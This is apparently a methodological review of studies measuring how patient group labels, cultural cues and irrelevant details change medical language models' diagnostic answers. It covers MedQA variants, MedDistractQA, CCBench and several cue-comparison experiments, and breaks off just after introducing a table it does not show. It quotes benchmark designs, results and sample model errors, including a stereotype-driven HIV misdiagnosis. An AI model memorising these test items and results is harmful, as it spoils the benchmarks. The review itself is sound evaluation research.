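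The medical check takes the most work. When the variants differ only in the group label, a clinician can read the original vignette once and confirm that the patient's group doesn't matter. The experts who worked with Shaier and colleagues approved 100 vignettes, which covered all 16,700 questions. Contextual details can be clinical evidence, so a clinician has to read each variant that includes one. Adding ten details, one at a time, to each of 100 vignettes would require 1,000 checks.

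None of these reasons reflects how a patient's background appears in real medical records. Chang and colleagues point out that tests often put a label at the start ("a lesbian patient"), where a doctor would write it only if it seemed clinically relevant.

### One added sentence about religion or sexual orientation

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, ran one of the few label-only experiments that include religion. They took 2,364 MedQA questions about adults and left out any that mentioned religion, sexual orientation or psychiatry. Just before the final question, they inserted one sentence stating that the patient was Catholic, Muslim or atheist, identified as heterosexual or homosexual, or both. Nine models answered the original and the altered questions. The table gives the original accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points for each single label.

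| Model | Original | Catholic | Muslim | Atheist | Heterosexual | Homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.58 | +1.15 | +0.09 | +0.60 | +0.72 | -0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.77 | +0.51 | -1.06 | -0.51 | -1.52 | -3.39 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.21 | -1.10 | -2.41 | -0.72 | -1.60 | -2.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.57 | -1.52 | -1.31 | -0.12 | -1.65 | -2.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.39 | -0.97 | -1.60 | -0.21 | -0.25 | -0.97 |
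| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.31 | -0.77 | -1.48 | -1.10 | -1.74 | -2.92 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.44 | -1.86 | -2.06 | -2.19 | -2.65 | -7.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.43 | -1.53 | -1.15 | -0.55 | -1.40 | -3.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.21 | -0.84 | -0.63 | -0.67 | -0.80 | -1.35 |
| Average | 70.77 | -0.77 | -1.29 | -0.61 | -1.21 | -2.69 |

The two religious labels had similar effects. "Catholic" changed accuracy by between +1.15 and -1.86 points, and "Muslim" by between +0.09 and -2.41. Six models did worse with "Muslim" than with "Catholic", and three did slightly better. "Heterosexual" lowered accuracy about as much on average as "Muslim" did, although one would not expect a medical model to stereotype heterosexual patients.

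The most likely explanation is that much of the drop comes from the odd sentence itself, because a model trained on exam questions may treat any unusual detail as a clue. But the averages don't prove this, since "Catholic" and "Muslim" could mislead a model on different questions, through different stereotypes, and still lower its score by the same number of points. To find out, a tester would have to compare the wrong answers given with each label.

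The label "homosexual" lowered accuracy more than "heterosexual" did in all nine models, and the average drop was more than twice as large. The two sentences differ only in that word, so their shared form cannot explain the gap.

Testoni and Calixto checked the changes in accuracy with McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

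(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

The change is significant at the usual 5% level if the result exceeds about 3.84. For example, if a label lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, the net loss is 35 questions. With 100 losses and 65 gains, the statistic is 7.4, which is clearly significant. With 250 losses and 215 gains, it is only 2.6, so the same drop could be due to chance. The more often a model changes its answers in both directions, the larger a drop has to be to reach significance.

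By this test, adding "homosexual" significantly lowered accuracy in all nine models except Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-30B. Accuracy also differed significantly between "homosexual" and "heterosexual" in OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. The religious labels produced only occasional significant drops in accuracy, and those tests compared each label with the original question, not "Muslim" with "Catholic".

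### The odd sentence and the group

A second experiment by Testoni and Calixto helps separate the effect of adding a sentence from the effect of the group it names. For four of the models, they moved the label from its own sentence into the opening description ("a 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual"). The gap in the table is the loss with "homosexual" minus the loss with "heterosexual".

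| Model | Heterosexual: own sentence | Heterosexual: in opening | Homosexual: own sentence | Homosexual: in opening | Gap: own sentence | Gap: in opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | -1.52 | -0.08 | -3.39 | -1.99 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | -1.74 | -0.47 | -2.92 | -1.36 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | -2.65 | -1.97 | -7.21 | -3.50 | 4.56 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | -1.40 | +0.04 | -3.05 | -1.48 | 1.65 | 1.52 |

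In three of the four models, "heterosexual" hardly lowered scores once it was part of the opening. "Homosexual" lowered them about half as much as before, but the gap between the two labels barely changed except in OpenBioLLM-70B. One would expect this pattern if a conspicuous sentence and the group it names each contributed to the original drop. The religious labels did not follow it. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, moving "Muslim" into the opening increased the loss slightly, from 1.48 to 1.78 points.

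The wording of a label can also affect the loss. When Testoni and Calixto replaced "homosexual" with "gay", the average loss across six models stayed at about 3.3 points, but the loss for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B rose from 2.37 to 4.78 points. That 2.4-point change is larger than the largest difference between "Muslim" and "Catholic" in any model (1.6 points), so the religious differences are too small to interpret with confidence when each religion has only one wording.

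The experiment had no neutral control. "Heterosexual" is an imperfect substitute because it brings up the patient's sex life. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a neutral control can change a conclusion. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes changed the answers in 14.9% of them, while paraphrasing a sentence changed the answers in 14.1%. A tester who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model was biased by gender, even though paraphrasing had almost the same effect.

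Yang and colleagues argue that no edit can change a patient's group alone, because every edit also changes the wording. They propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about six. The comparison still detected clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. However, equal shares of changed answers can hide a real difference, because they don't reflect what the new answers are.

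A model's answers can also change when the same question is repeated without any edits. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs of the same prompt. They also cite research in which 20.3% of six models' answers to MedQA questions changed when labels were added. The second figure means little unless we know how many answers would have changed without the labels.

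Their own experiment included this baseline, testing 17 models, some in several configurations, on pain cases that either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the larger set of cases, nearly all differences in rated pain were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The result does not cover religion, and it is weaker for opioid prescriptions, where the first part of the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

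Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, used a fuller set of controls. They added an instruction to consider health disparities to medical questions and counted how often 47 models mentioned demographic details absent from the question. For comparison, they added a nonsense instruction about "aerodynamic shortcuts" and a sensible one of similar length about avoiding diagnostic errors. The rate rose from 0.7% to 33.1% with the disparities instruction and stayed at 0.7% with the nonsense one. The instruction's meaning must therefore have caused the rise. The same three-way comparison would work for a sentence about a patient's religion.

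### Confidence and free-text answers

Some clinical systems pass a case to a doctor when the model is unsure. This is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right more often when it is more confident. Testoni and Calixto measured confidence by asking each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and looking at how widely the answers varied. If pₖ is the share of answers that chose option k, then

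confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 4, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even split between two options gives 0.5. The researchers then calculated the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 1 if the model was fully confident and 0.25 if its confidence was 0.5, so lower scores are better.

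Adding the label "homosexual" raised the Brier score by 29% in Llama-3.1-70B and by 32% in OpenBioLLM-70B. "Heterosexual" raised it by about 14% in both models, and the religious labels by 7% to 16%. These percentages are large partly because the original scores were low, at 0.08 and 0.10. The Brier score also rises when a model makes more mistakes at the same level of confidence, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Expected calibration error is a purer measure of calibration. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. When "homosexual" was added, this error rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points in Llama-3.1-70B but stayed at 5.5 in GPT-5.1, even though GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by 6%. The paper's phrase "calibration crisis" is therefore too strong for GPT-5.1.

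Adding the label "homosexual" lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 3.05 points, but its confidence fell by only 0.13 points and stayed above 91%. A system that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed most of the additional errors.

To find out whether the answer options were responsible, Testoni and Calixto removed them and had three models answer in their own words. This test covered only the labels for sexual orientation. GPT-5-mini graded the answers against the official ones, a method known as LLM-as-judge. An intensive care doctor independently graded 82 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of them.

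| Model | Original accuracy | Heterosexual | Homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.12 | -1.51 | -3.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.47 | +0.17 | -1.82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.25 | -0.64 | -3.81 |

All three losses with "homosexual" were significant, and GPT-5.1 lost nearly three times as many points as it had when given answer options. The judge disagreed with the doctor 11% of the time, which is larger than any of these effects. The judge's errors would distort the comparison only if they were more frequent on one version than on the other, which is possible because the judge is also a language model.

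One of GPT-5.1's errors points to a stereotype. The vignette described kidney failure caused by cirrhosis of the liver. When the word "homosexual" was added, the model confidently diagnosed kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing in the case supported. An odd but unrelated sentence would be unlikely to lead it to HIV. A single example cannot establish how common such errors are, but reading the wrong answers can reveal a cause that can't be seen in accuracy figures.

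### Two labels do not simply add up

If two labels acted independently, their joint effect would be the sum of their separate effects. Any difference from that sum is an interaction effect. Results from four of the nine models show how much this interaction effect varied when Testoni and Calixto described a patient as both homosexual and Catholic.

| Model | Homosexual | Catholic | Sum | Both labels | Interaction effect |
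|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | -2.37 | -1.10 | -3.47 | -5.58 | -2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -2.62 | -1.52 | -4.14 | -4.19 | -0.05 |
| GPT-5.1 | -1.35 | -0.84 | -2.19 | -0.59 | +1.60 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | -7.21 | -1.86 | -9.07 | -5.10 | +3.97 |

Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B did worse with both labels than the sum of their separate effects would predict, while GPT-5.1 did better with both than with either one alone. Shaier and colleagues found a similar split in 2023. In one of their models, "homosexual" changed 14 of 100 answers and "homosexual female" changed 23. In the other, the same labels changed 15 and 9.

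Testoni and Calixto conclude that combined identities often do more harm than the separate labels would suggest, but their accuracy figures support a weaker claim. They combined "homosexual" with each of three religious labels in nine models, for 27 combinations. Accuracy fell further than with either label alone in 15 of them, but further than the two separate drops added together in only 8.

The odd sentence may explain part of this. Let s be the effect of any added sentence, a and b the effects of the two labels, and i their true interaction. Each label alone then changes accuracy by s + a or s + b. Because both labels appeared in one sentence, together they change it by s + a + b + i. Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect leaves

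(s + a + b + i) − (s + a) − (s + b) = i − s

If an added sentence lowers the score by one point (s = −1) and the labels don't interact, the calculation still gives +1. The labels then appear to offset each other only because the sum counts the sentence's effect twice. Using the "heterosexual" result as a rough estimate of s changes the interaction from +1.60 to +0.80 for GPT-5.1 and from −2.11 to −3.71 for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. These are differences between several noisy figures, so only the larger ones deserve much weight.

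Combinations of majority labels can also lower a model's score. Describing a patient as heterosexual and Catholic lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 2.71 points, almost as much as the label "homosexual" alone.

### What a label-only test can establish

A matched pair of vignettes can show that an edit changed the answer, if the tester repeats the question often enough to rule out random variation. The main limit of this design is that it cannot show why the model responded to the change, according to *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026), which covers a matched-pair experiment on psychiatric diagnoses. A neutral control lets the tester subtract the effect of added text. The tester can also try several labels in the same sentence, one at a time, to find out whether the model treats one group worse than another.

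Even then, the result applies only to the wording and position tested. Changing either can halve or double the loss, as the embedded version and the word "gay" showed. A tester who wants to make a claim about Muslims, not just about the sentence "The patient is Muslim", needs to test several phrasings and positions for each group.

A label-only test also doesn't measure how a model responds to contextual cues, which can mislead even a model that handles the label well. To compare the effects of label and context, an experiment must vary them separately.

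Finally, a model can perform equally for two groups and still give both poor answers. Chang and colleagues gave four models 38 prompts about the care of sexual and gender minorities, most of them paired with a version that did not mention the patient's identity. Medically trained reviewers judged 43% to 62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned the identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. These models would look fair if they were judged only by the difference between the two versions.

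## Experiments that change the story without naming a group

Mentioning a patient's visit to a mosque can mislead a model because it hints at the patient's religion, or because it is one more detail the model can misinterpret. Experiments with details unrelated to culture measure the second effect.

### Details with no cultural meaning

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, a version of MedQA with one distracting sentence added to each question. GPT-4o wrote each sentence around a medical term from one of the wrong answers. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, and others applied it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

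One question is about which virus caused a boy's painful urination. In the altered version, the boy jokes that the plot of a favourite mystery novel is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called the joke a "hint" and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA.

| Type of model | Loss: term in a non-medical sense | Loss: term attached to a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Open, general | 10.9% | 10.6% |
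| Open, medical | 10.0% | 9.0% |

Accuracy losses for individual models ranged from 1.3% to 17.9%. Models that did better on the original questions usually lost less, but medical training did not reliably reduce the loss. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. Even relevant text could lower accuracy. When Vishwanath and colleagues supplied passages from a standard medical textbook, the effect ranged from a 10.3% loss to a 1.9% gain.

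MedDistractQA is harsher than a neutral control because every added sentence points towards a wrong answer. A cultural detail can do the same by accident. If the man in the appendicitis vignette fell ill after a shared meal at the mosque, the meal would point towards gastroenteritis, one of the options.

*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a neutral control. The researchers, all at Amazon, took 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA and removed the answer options. For each case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten "red herrings", everyday sentences about hobbies, work or a new fishing boat, for example, and the researchers scattered them through the text. A clinician read the sentences for 51 of the cases and found none that should affect the diagnosis. Nine open-weight models then answered each version three times,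 and Claude graded the answers.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | With ten red herrings (%) | Change (points) | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.86 | 79.36 | -1.50 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.59 | 70.51 | -2.08 | No |
| MedGemma-27B | 58.72 | 56.32 | -2.40 | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.00 | 57.75 | -3.25 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.57 | 59.05 | -3.52 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.95 | 36.20 | -4.75 | Yes |
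| Mistral-8x7B | 40.49 | 34.90 | -5.59 | Yes |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.03 | 28.58 | -6.45 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.87 | 29.49 | -9.38 | Yes |

For two of the weaker models, Cai and colleagues also varied the number and position of the sentences, and replaced every character in them with a blank space.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy (%) | Mistral-8x7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.87 | 40.49 |
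| One sentence | 35.42 | 38.80 |
| Five sentences, scattered | 29.23 | 35.68 |
| Ten sentences, scattered | 29.49 | 34.90 |
| Ten sentences in one block | 32.94 | 36.91 |
| Blank spaces of the same length | 38.97 | 39.91 |

Adding blank spaces did almost no harm, so the models were reacting to the meaning of the added sentences rather than the extra length. The sentences did more harm when scattered through the text than when grouped in a single block, perhaps because a paragraph that is plainly about something else is easier for a model to ignore. A contextual cue appears in the middle of the clinical story, so a fair control sentence should too.

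One red herring, an ordinary sentence, lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, by 3.45 points. The same model's score fell about as much (3.56 points) in Testoni and Calixto's free-text test when they added the label "homosexual", and less (1.51 points) when they added "heterosexual". The two studies used different questions and graders, so the comparison is rough.

In one case, a man develops kidney failure after a heart procedure, and an added sentence mentions that he has had granite kitchen countertops installed. The answer from gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the nine models, called the countertops irrelevant and diagnosed cholesterol fragments blocking the blood vessels. Llama-3.1-8B diagnosed a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma (a disease that hardens tissue), on the grounds that granite contains silica and silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma. Silica dust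 is linked to scleroderma, but nothing in the case suggests that the man had cut the stone. A model trained on enough medical information can connect almost any detail to some disease, so a tester should try several neutral sentences.

Irrelevant details seem to affect stronger models less, so the allowance made for distraction can probably be smaller for them. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read chest X-rays. When researchers added up to five irrelevant earlier reports to each case, the most advanced models were the least affected and general open models the most.

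### Whether clinicians change their answers too

A model that changes its decision when a patient's story changes may be responding to something reasonable if doctors do the same. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 36 American medical students. They rewrote 200 cases to produce 800 texts in all. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of") or more expressive ("wow", "really"). In a separate set, AI agents turned the case into a conversation between doctor and patient, and GPT-4 then summarized the patient's side.

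Three students read each text, and each model answered three times. Both the students and the models judged whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed tests or other resources. On average, the students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did. There was no reference answer, so the gap does not show who was right.

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes of gender and style affect models more than people. Their measure of stability was mutual information, which is higher the better one can predict the answer to the altered case from the answer to the original:

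mutual information = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the altered version, and the sum covers every combination of yes and no. The measure is flawed for this purpose because a reader who almost always gives the same answer leaves little to predict, so the score is low even if no answer ever changes. Two invented readers illustrate the problem.

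| Reader | Cases answered "yes" | Answers that change | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.28 |
| B | 2% | 0% | 0.14 |

Reader B is perfectly stable but scores half as high as reader A. The tested models resembled reader B on two of the three questions. They almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources. Their low scores therefore don't show that gender or style changed their decisions more than it changed the students'.

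For the conversations and summaries, Gourabathina and colleagues used the share of answers that changed, which is easier to interpret. The students' answers changed more often than the models', by about 20 percentage points. After reading an AI-written summary, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often. The summary may have left out or softened a symptom, which would be a good reason to change the decision. The students' figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people, because no student saw two versions of the same case. A better comparison would give doctors the same contextual cues as the models and also measure how often two doctors disagree about an unaltered vignette.

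### CCBench and culture shown through conversation

None of these experiments involves a cultural detail. A detail that implies a culture should sometimes change the reply, and CCBench measures whether models make such changes. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (July 2026) built CCBench's health version in five steps.

1. They collected written health profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. A Gemini model extracted 95 norms from them, such as eating halal food or hesitating to question a doctor, and linked each norm to one or more values.
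2. They created ten personas (fictional users) for each culture and decided at random which of its values each persona accepts. A persona follows a norm if it accepts most of the linked values and avoids the norm if it rejects most of them. A tie makes the persona neutral.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations between each persona and an AI assistant, three of them on health and everyday problems. The researchers filtered out statements of identity but kept hints, such as the greeting "Namaste" or a remark about halal food.
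4. They selected 52 real questions from online health forums and asked each one on behalf of all 60 personas, which makes 3,120 cases.
5. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of how an answer should suit each persona, with one item for every norm the persona follows or avoids. It then graded the tested models' answers against the checklists.

For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions is linked to respect for authority and politeness. A persona who accepts both values follows the norm, and one who rejects both avoids it. If the persona accepts only one, the checklist leaves the norm out. This design lets two people from the same culture want different things, which a test built on group labels can't do.

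The follow rate is the share of checklist items that an answer meets among the norms the persona follows. The avoid rate is the same share among the norms the persona avoids. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate ÷ (follow rate + avoid rate)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers. Rates of 6.5% and 51.7% have an ordinary average of 0.291 but a harmonic mean of only 0.115, so a model can't earn a high score by doing well on one rate alone. GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models tested, with these results:

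| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Published score | Score recalculated from the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| The question and the persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 | 0.309 |

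GPT-5.2's published score for the question alone is lower than its published rates imply, and so are the other four models' scores in that condition. With the recalculated scores, adding the conversations nearly doubles GPT-5.2's score, rather than tripling it as in the published figures.

### What the avoid rate measures

Generic advice can raise a model's avoid rate because it suits many people who reject a cultural norm. A diet plan that never mentions halal food, for instance, already suits someone who doesn't keep halal. GPT-5.2 reached an avoid rate of 47.3% when it knew nothing about the persona, so it had no cultural hint to resist and could not have been tailoring its answers. Varadarajan and colleagues nevertheless describe the avoid rate as a measure of resistance to stereotypes, and they conclude that models resist stereotypes better than they accommodate cultural norms. They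 partly concede the role of generic advice in their conclusion, where they say that models seem to resist stereotypes mainly because their default answers lack cultural markers.

The change from the no-context condition is more informative. Earlier conversations raised GPT-5.2's follow rate by 3.0 points and its avoid rate by 4.4 points, so most of the apparent difference between the two rates was present before the model saw any cultural cue.

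With the conversations added, the avoid rate rose in four of the five models and fell by less than two points in Llama-90B. It should have fallen if hints such as "Namaste" had led models to assume that a persona kept every Nepali custom, so this is weak evidence that the hints did not trigger much stereotyping. When the prompt stated the norms, however, the avoid rate fell from 38.2% to 27.7% in DeepSeek-R1 and from 39.7% to 25.5% in Llama-90B. These models may have accommodated customs merely because the prompt mentioned them, even though it said the persona rejected them. Qwen-3.5-397B's scores also fell sharply in this condition, but that model often failed to produce a final answer when it received extra context.

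The automatic grader, GPT-5.2, adds further uncertainty. Two human annotators checked 50 answers and agreed with each other 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. With conversations, GPT-5.2 marked roughly 29% of items as met overall, and two graders marking at random at that rate would agree 59% of the time by chance. This is only a rough guide, because the 50 checked answers may have had a different mix. Still, the grader is too unreliable to take a follow rate of 6.5% literally. Comparisons between conditions are safer because the same grader marked them all, but a gain of three points is small.

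It is also unclear what a good follow rate would be. Nobody measured how many checklist items a doctor would meet, or how many a member of the culture would want met. One Chinese norm is to avoid appointments on dates containing a 4, which a sensible answer about a skin rash would probably not mention. Another is to stop taking prescribed medicine once symptoms fade. A doctor should take that habit into account by explaining why the patient needs to finish the course. A low follow rate could therefore mean that a model missed the cues, ignored them, or rightly judged that most of them were irrelevant to the question.

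When the norms were stated outright, GPT-5.2 no longer had to infer anything, yet it still met only 22.2% of the checklist items. Failure to notice hints explains some of the low follow rate, but most of it must come from how the model uses what it knows or from the checklists themselves.

Māori personas had notably high avoid rates, while Afghan personas had low rates of both kinds and an average score of 0.088. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that Māori words and customs are distinctive and so easier for models to detect, but a higher starting point for generic answers could produce the same pattern. The personas come from written profiles, so the figures are not evidence about the care of actual Māori patients.

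CCBench tests whether models fail to adapt to a user's culture, whereas the MedQA experiments test whether cultural details change a model's answer when they shouldn't. CCBench has no reference diagnoses, so it can't show whether a cultural hint makes a model's diagnoses less accurate. It also has no condition that states only the persona's group, such as "the user is Nepali", so its results can't be used to compare contextual cues with cultural identifiers.

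### Different cues for the same group

Research on race, gender and age has made that comparison, mostly outside medicine. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,666 questions and collected 10.5 million answers. The questions covered eight tasks, including advising whether to see a doctor, judging whether a medical claim is true and suggesting what salary to ask for. Six cues conveyed the user's gender, race or age. Two were names and two were outright statements, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt (a developer's background instructions to the model). The other two were earlier conversations, one set written by people and one by a language model.

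For each cue, the researchers looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic.

| Cue | Combinations with significant group differences, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |
| Earlier conversation written by a person | 9 |
| Outright statement in the user's message | 20 |

A study that used only names would have found almost no bias, while one that used only outright statements would have found it nearly everywhere. Earlier conversations are the most natural of the six cues, since real users leave clues about themselves there without meaning to. They produced differences in nine combinations, and in only two of those did any other cue produce the same differences.

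These disagreements are easy to miss because answers under different cues were highly correlated overall (0.91 to 0.96), mainly because the question largely determines the answer. Two cues can produce similar answers to most questions and still show opposite results for which group the model favours. Tonneau and colleagues found such reversals for race in eight of nine combinations of task and model. In roughly a third of cases, a study using one cue would have found a racial difference in the opposite direction from the one most cues showed.

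Medical advice was among the more sensitive tasks. Weeber and colleagues found group differences in 10 of 18 combinations of cue and characteristic when users asked whether to seek care, compared with 6 of 18 when models judged medical claims. Not every difference is an error, since age can be a good reason for caution and models told older users to seek care over 10 percentage points more often when the prompt stated their age.

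### Why indirect cues sometimes do more harm than labels

In the experiments by Weeber and colleagues, outright statements produced the most differences between groups. But in Vedula and colleagues' ImplicitBBQ test, indirect cues produced far more stereotyping than labels did. The test scores bias from -1 to 1, where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. When the text contained too little information to answer, eight open-weight models averaged 0.05 with labels and 0.31 with cues such as daily prayers.

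As a control, Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with neutral statements such as "Person A has a blue pen". The models then correctly declined to choose at least 93% of the time, so the layout of the prompt can't explain the bias.

The two studies probably conflict because their tasks allow different answers. In ImplicitBBQ, "unknown" is an option and often the right answer. Training may have made models cautious enough to choose it when they see a group label, but not when they see a mention of prayer. Most of the tasks that Weeber and colleagues used require a choice, such as yes or no, so a model can't answer "unknown" and may treat a stated group as relevant information. MedQA is more like those tasks because it has no "unknown" option. The ImplicitBBQ result is therefore weak evidence that mentioning a mosque will mislead a medical model more than the word "Muslim" will.

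Three other details of ImplicitBBQ limit what it can say about medicine:

- The average score for indirect religious cues was 0.11, much lower than for caste (0.60) or social class (0.43).
- When the text contained enough information to answer, the average score with indirect cues was only 0.03. A textbook case of appendicitis resembles this condition, while a vignette with vague symptoms leaves more room for stereotypes.
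- Closed models showed much less bias. With indirect cues, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. GPT-5-mini did become less careful, correctly declining to choose in 42% of cases compared with 89% under labels, but its choices leaned only slightly towards stereotypes.

An indirect cue can also change a model's answer even when the model does not infer the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues asked their three models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users over 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, about 10% of the time from dialect, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, never inferred from African American Vernacular English that a user was Black. Dialect still shifted its answers more than it shifted those of the other two models, apparently through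 the wording itself.

The same check would be useful for medical vignettes. A tester could ask the model to identify the patient's likely religion, if any. If mentioning the mosque changes the diagnosis but the model does not identify the patient as Muslim, a stereotype about Muslims is an unlikely cause. The answer is only a rough guide, since a model may associate a detail with a group without naming the group when asked.

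### Varying prompt language and stated culture separately

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) independently varied an indirect signal of culture, the prompt's language, and an outright statement of it, the country where someone grew up. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a short message from a friend who had no energy and found it hard to concentrate. The prompt was in English or Chinese, and it told the model to answer like someone who had grown up in the United States or China. They ran each of the four combinations 100 times per model. The models rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely they were to recommend a therapist.

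In ChatGPT-4o, language affected the recommendation, with an average likelihood of 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, while the stated culture made no significant difference. Depression ratings varied much less: they were 1.5 points higher in English than in Chinese, and 2.3 points higher when the prompt specified China than when it specified the United States.

DeepSeek-V3 responded to both signals. These averages for its recommendation follow from the published means and differences:

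| Prompt language | Stated culture: United States | Stated culture: China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.9 | 67.1 |
| Chinese | 56.2 | 36.0 |

Changing only the language of the English prompt with an American background lowered the likelihood by 16.7 points, and changing only the stated culture lowered it by about 5.8. Changing both lowered it by 36.9 points. The separate effects add up to only 22.5, so the interaction effect was about -14.4 points. A study that varied only one of the signals would have missed this interaction. Oddly, DeepSeek-V3 also gave exactly 40 for depression on the other rating in all 200 answers to Chinese prompts.

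These shifts cannot be called errors, because Jia and colleagues instructed the models to imitate people from a particular background. They also cite research in which bilingual people, too, held more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read a scenario in English. The prompt stated the background of both the imagined adviser and the friend, unlike a vignette that labels only the patient. All 800 answers concern a single message. The repetitions show that each model's shift on that message was not random, but a different or more severe symptom might produce another pattern.

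## The experiment that varies label and context separately

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri used a similar two-way design with medical exam questions. They gave five models versions of each question with a cultural identifier, a contextual cue, both or neither. No other medical experiment seems to have varied the two separately. They conclude that models are more sensitive to identifiers than to context, but in the two strongest models, either cue alone had almost no effect, while both together lowered accuracy by four to seven percentage points. This result is shaky because some of the published statistics can't be right and something other than culture could have caused the drop.

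### From 150 questions to 1,650 texts

The researchers took 150 random questions from the MedQA test set. They chose three groups that often face unfair treatment, both in society and from AI: Indigenous Canadians, Middle-Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians. A language model then edited every question for every group in three ways, guided by sample edits in its prompt:

- **Identifier only:** the first sentence names the group, as in "a 31-year-old Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city".
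- **Context only:** the situation changes, so that the symptoms begin during evening prayer at a mosque, for example.
- **Both:** the text contains both changes.

Making three edits for each of three groups turned the 150 original questions into 1,350 cultural variants. The originals and 150 neutral controls brought the total to 1,650 texts. Each neutral control was an original question with the same sentence about a family member and ID added at the start. A clinician reviewed each edited question and confirmed that the added text did not change the correct answer.

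In one published example, a 39-year-old man's chest pain begins at a local bar. In the context-only versions, it begins at a community gathering (Indigenous), after a heavy meal at a religious gathering (Muslim) or at a family wedding (Southeast Asian). People everywhere go to family weddings, so this cue hardly suggests Southeast Asia. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri acknowledge that the editing model reused settings such as family gatherings across questions. Many of the contextual cues were therefore probably much weaker than the identifiers.

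The five models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of MedGemma, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered in two styles, one with only the letter of its choice and the other with two or three sentences of explanation before the letter. Some of the longer answers lacked a letter, so the researchers dropped three questions and kept 147 for that style.

### Accuracy with one cue and with both

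The published percentages for letter-only answers correspond to these numbers of correct answers out of 150:

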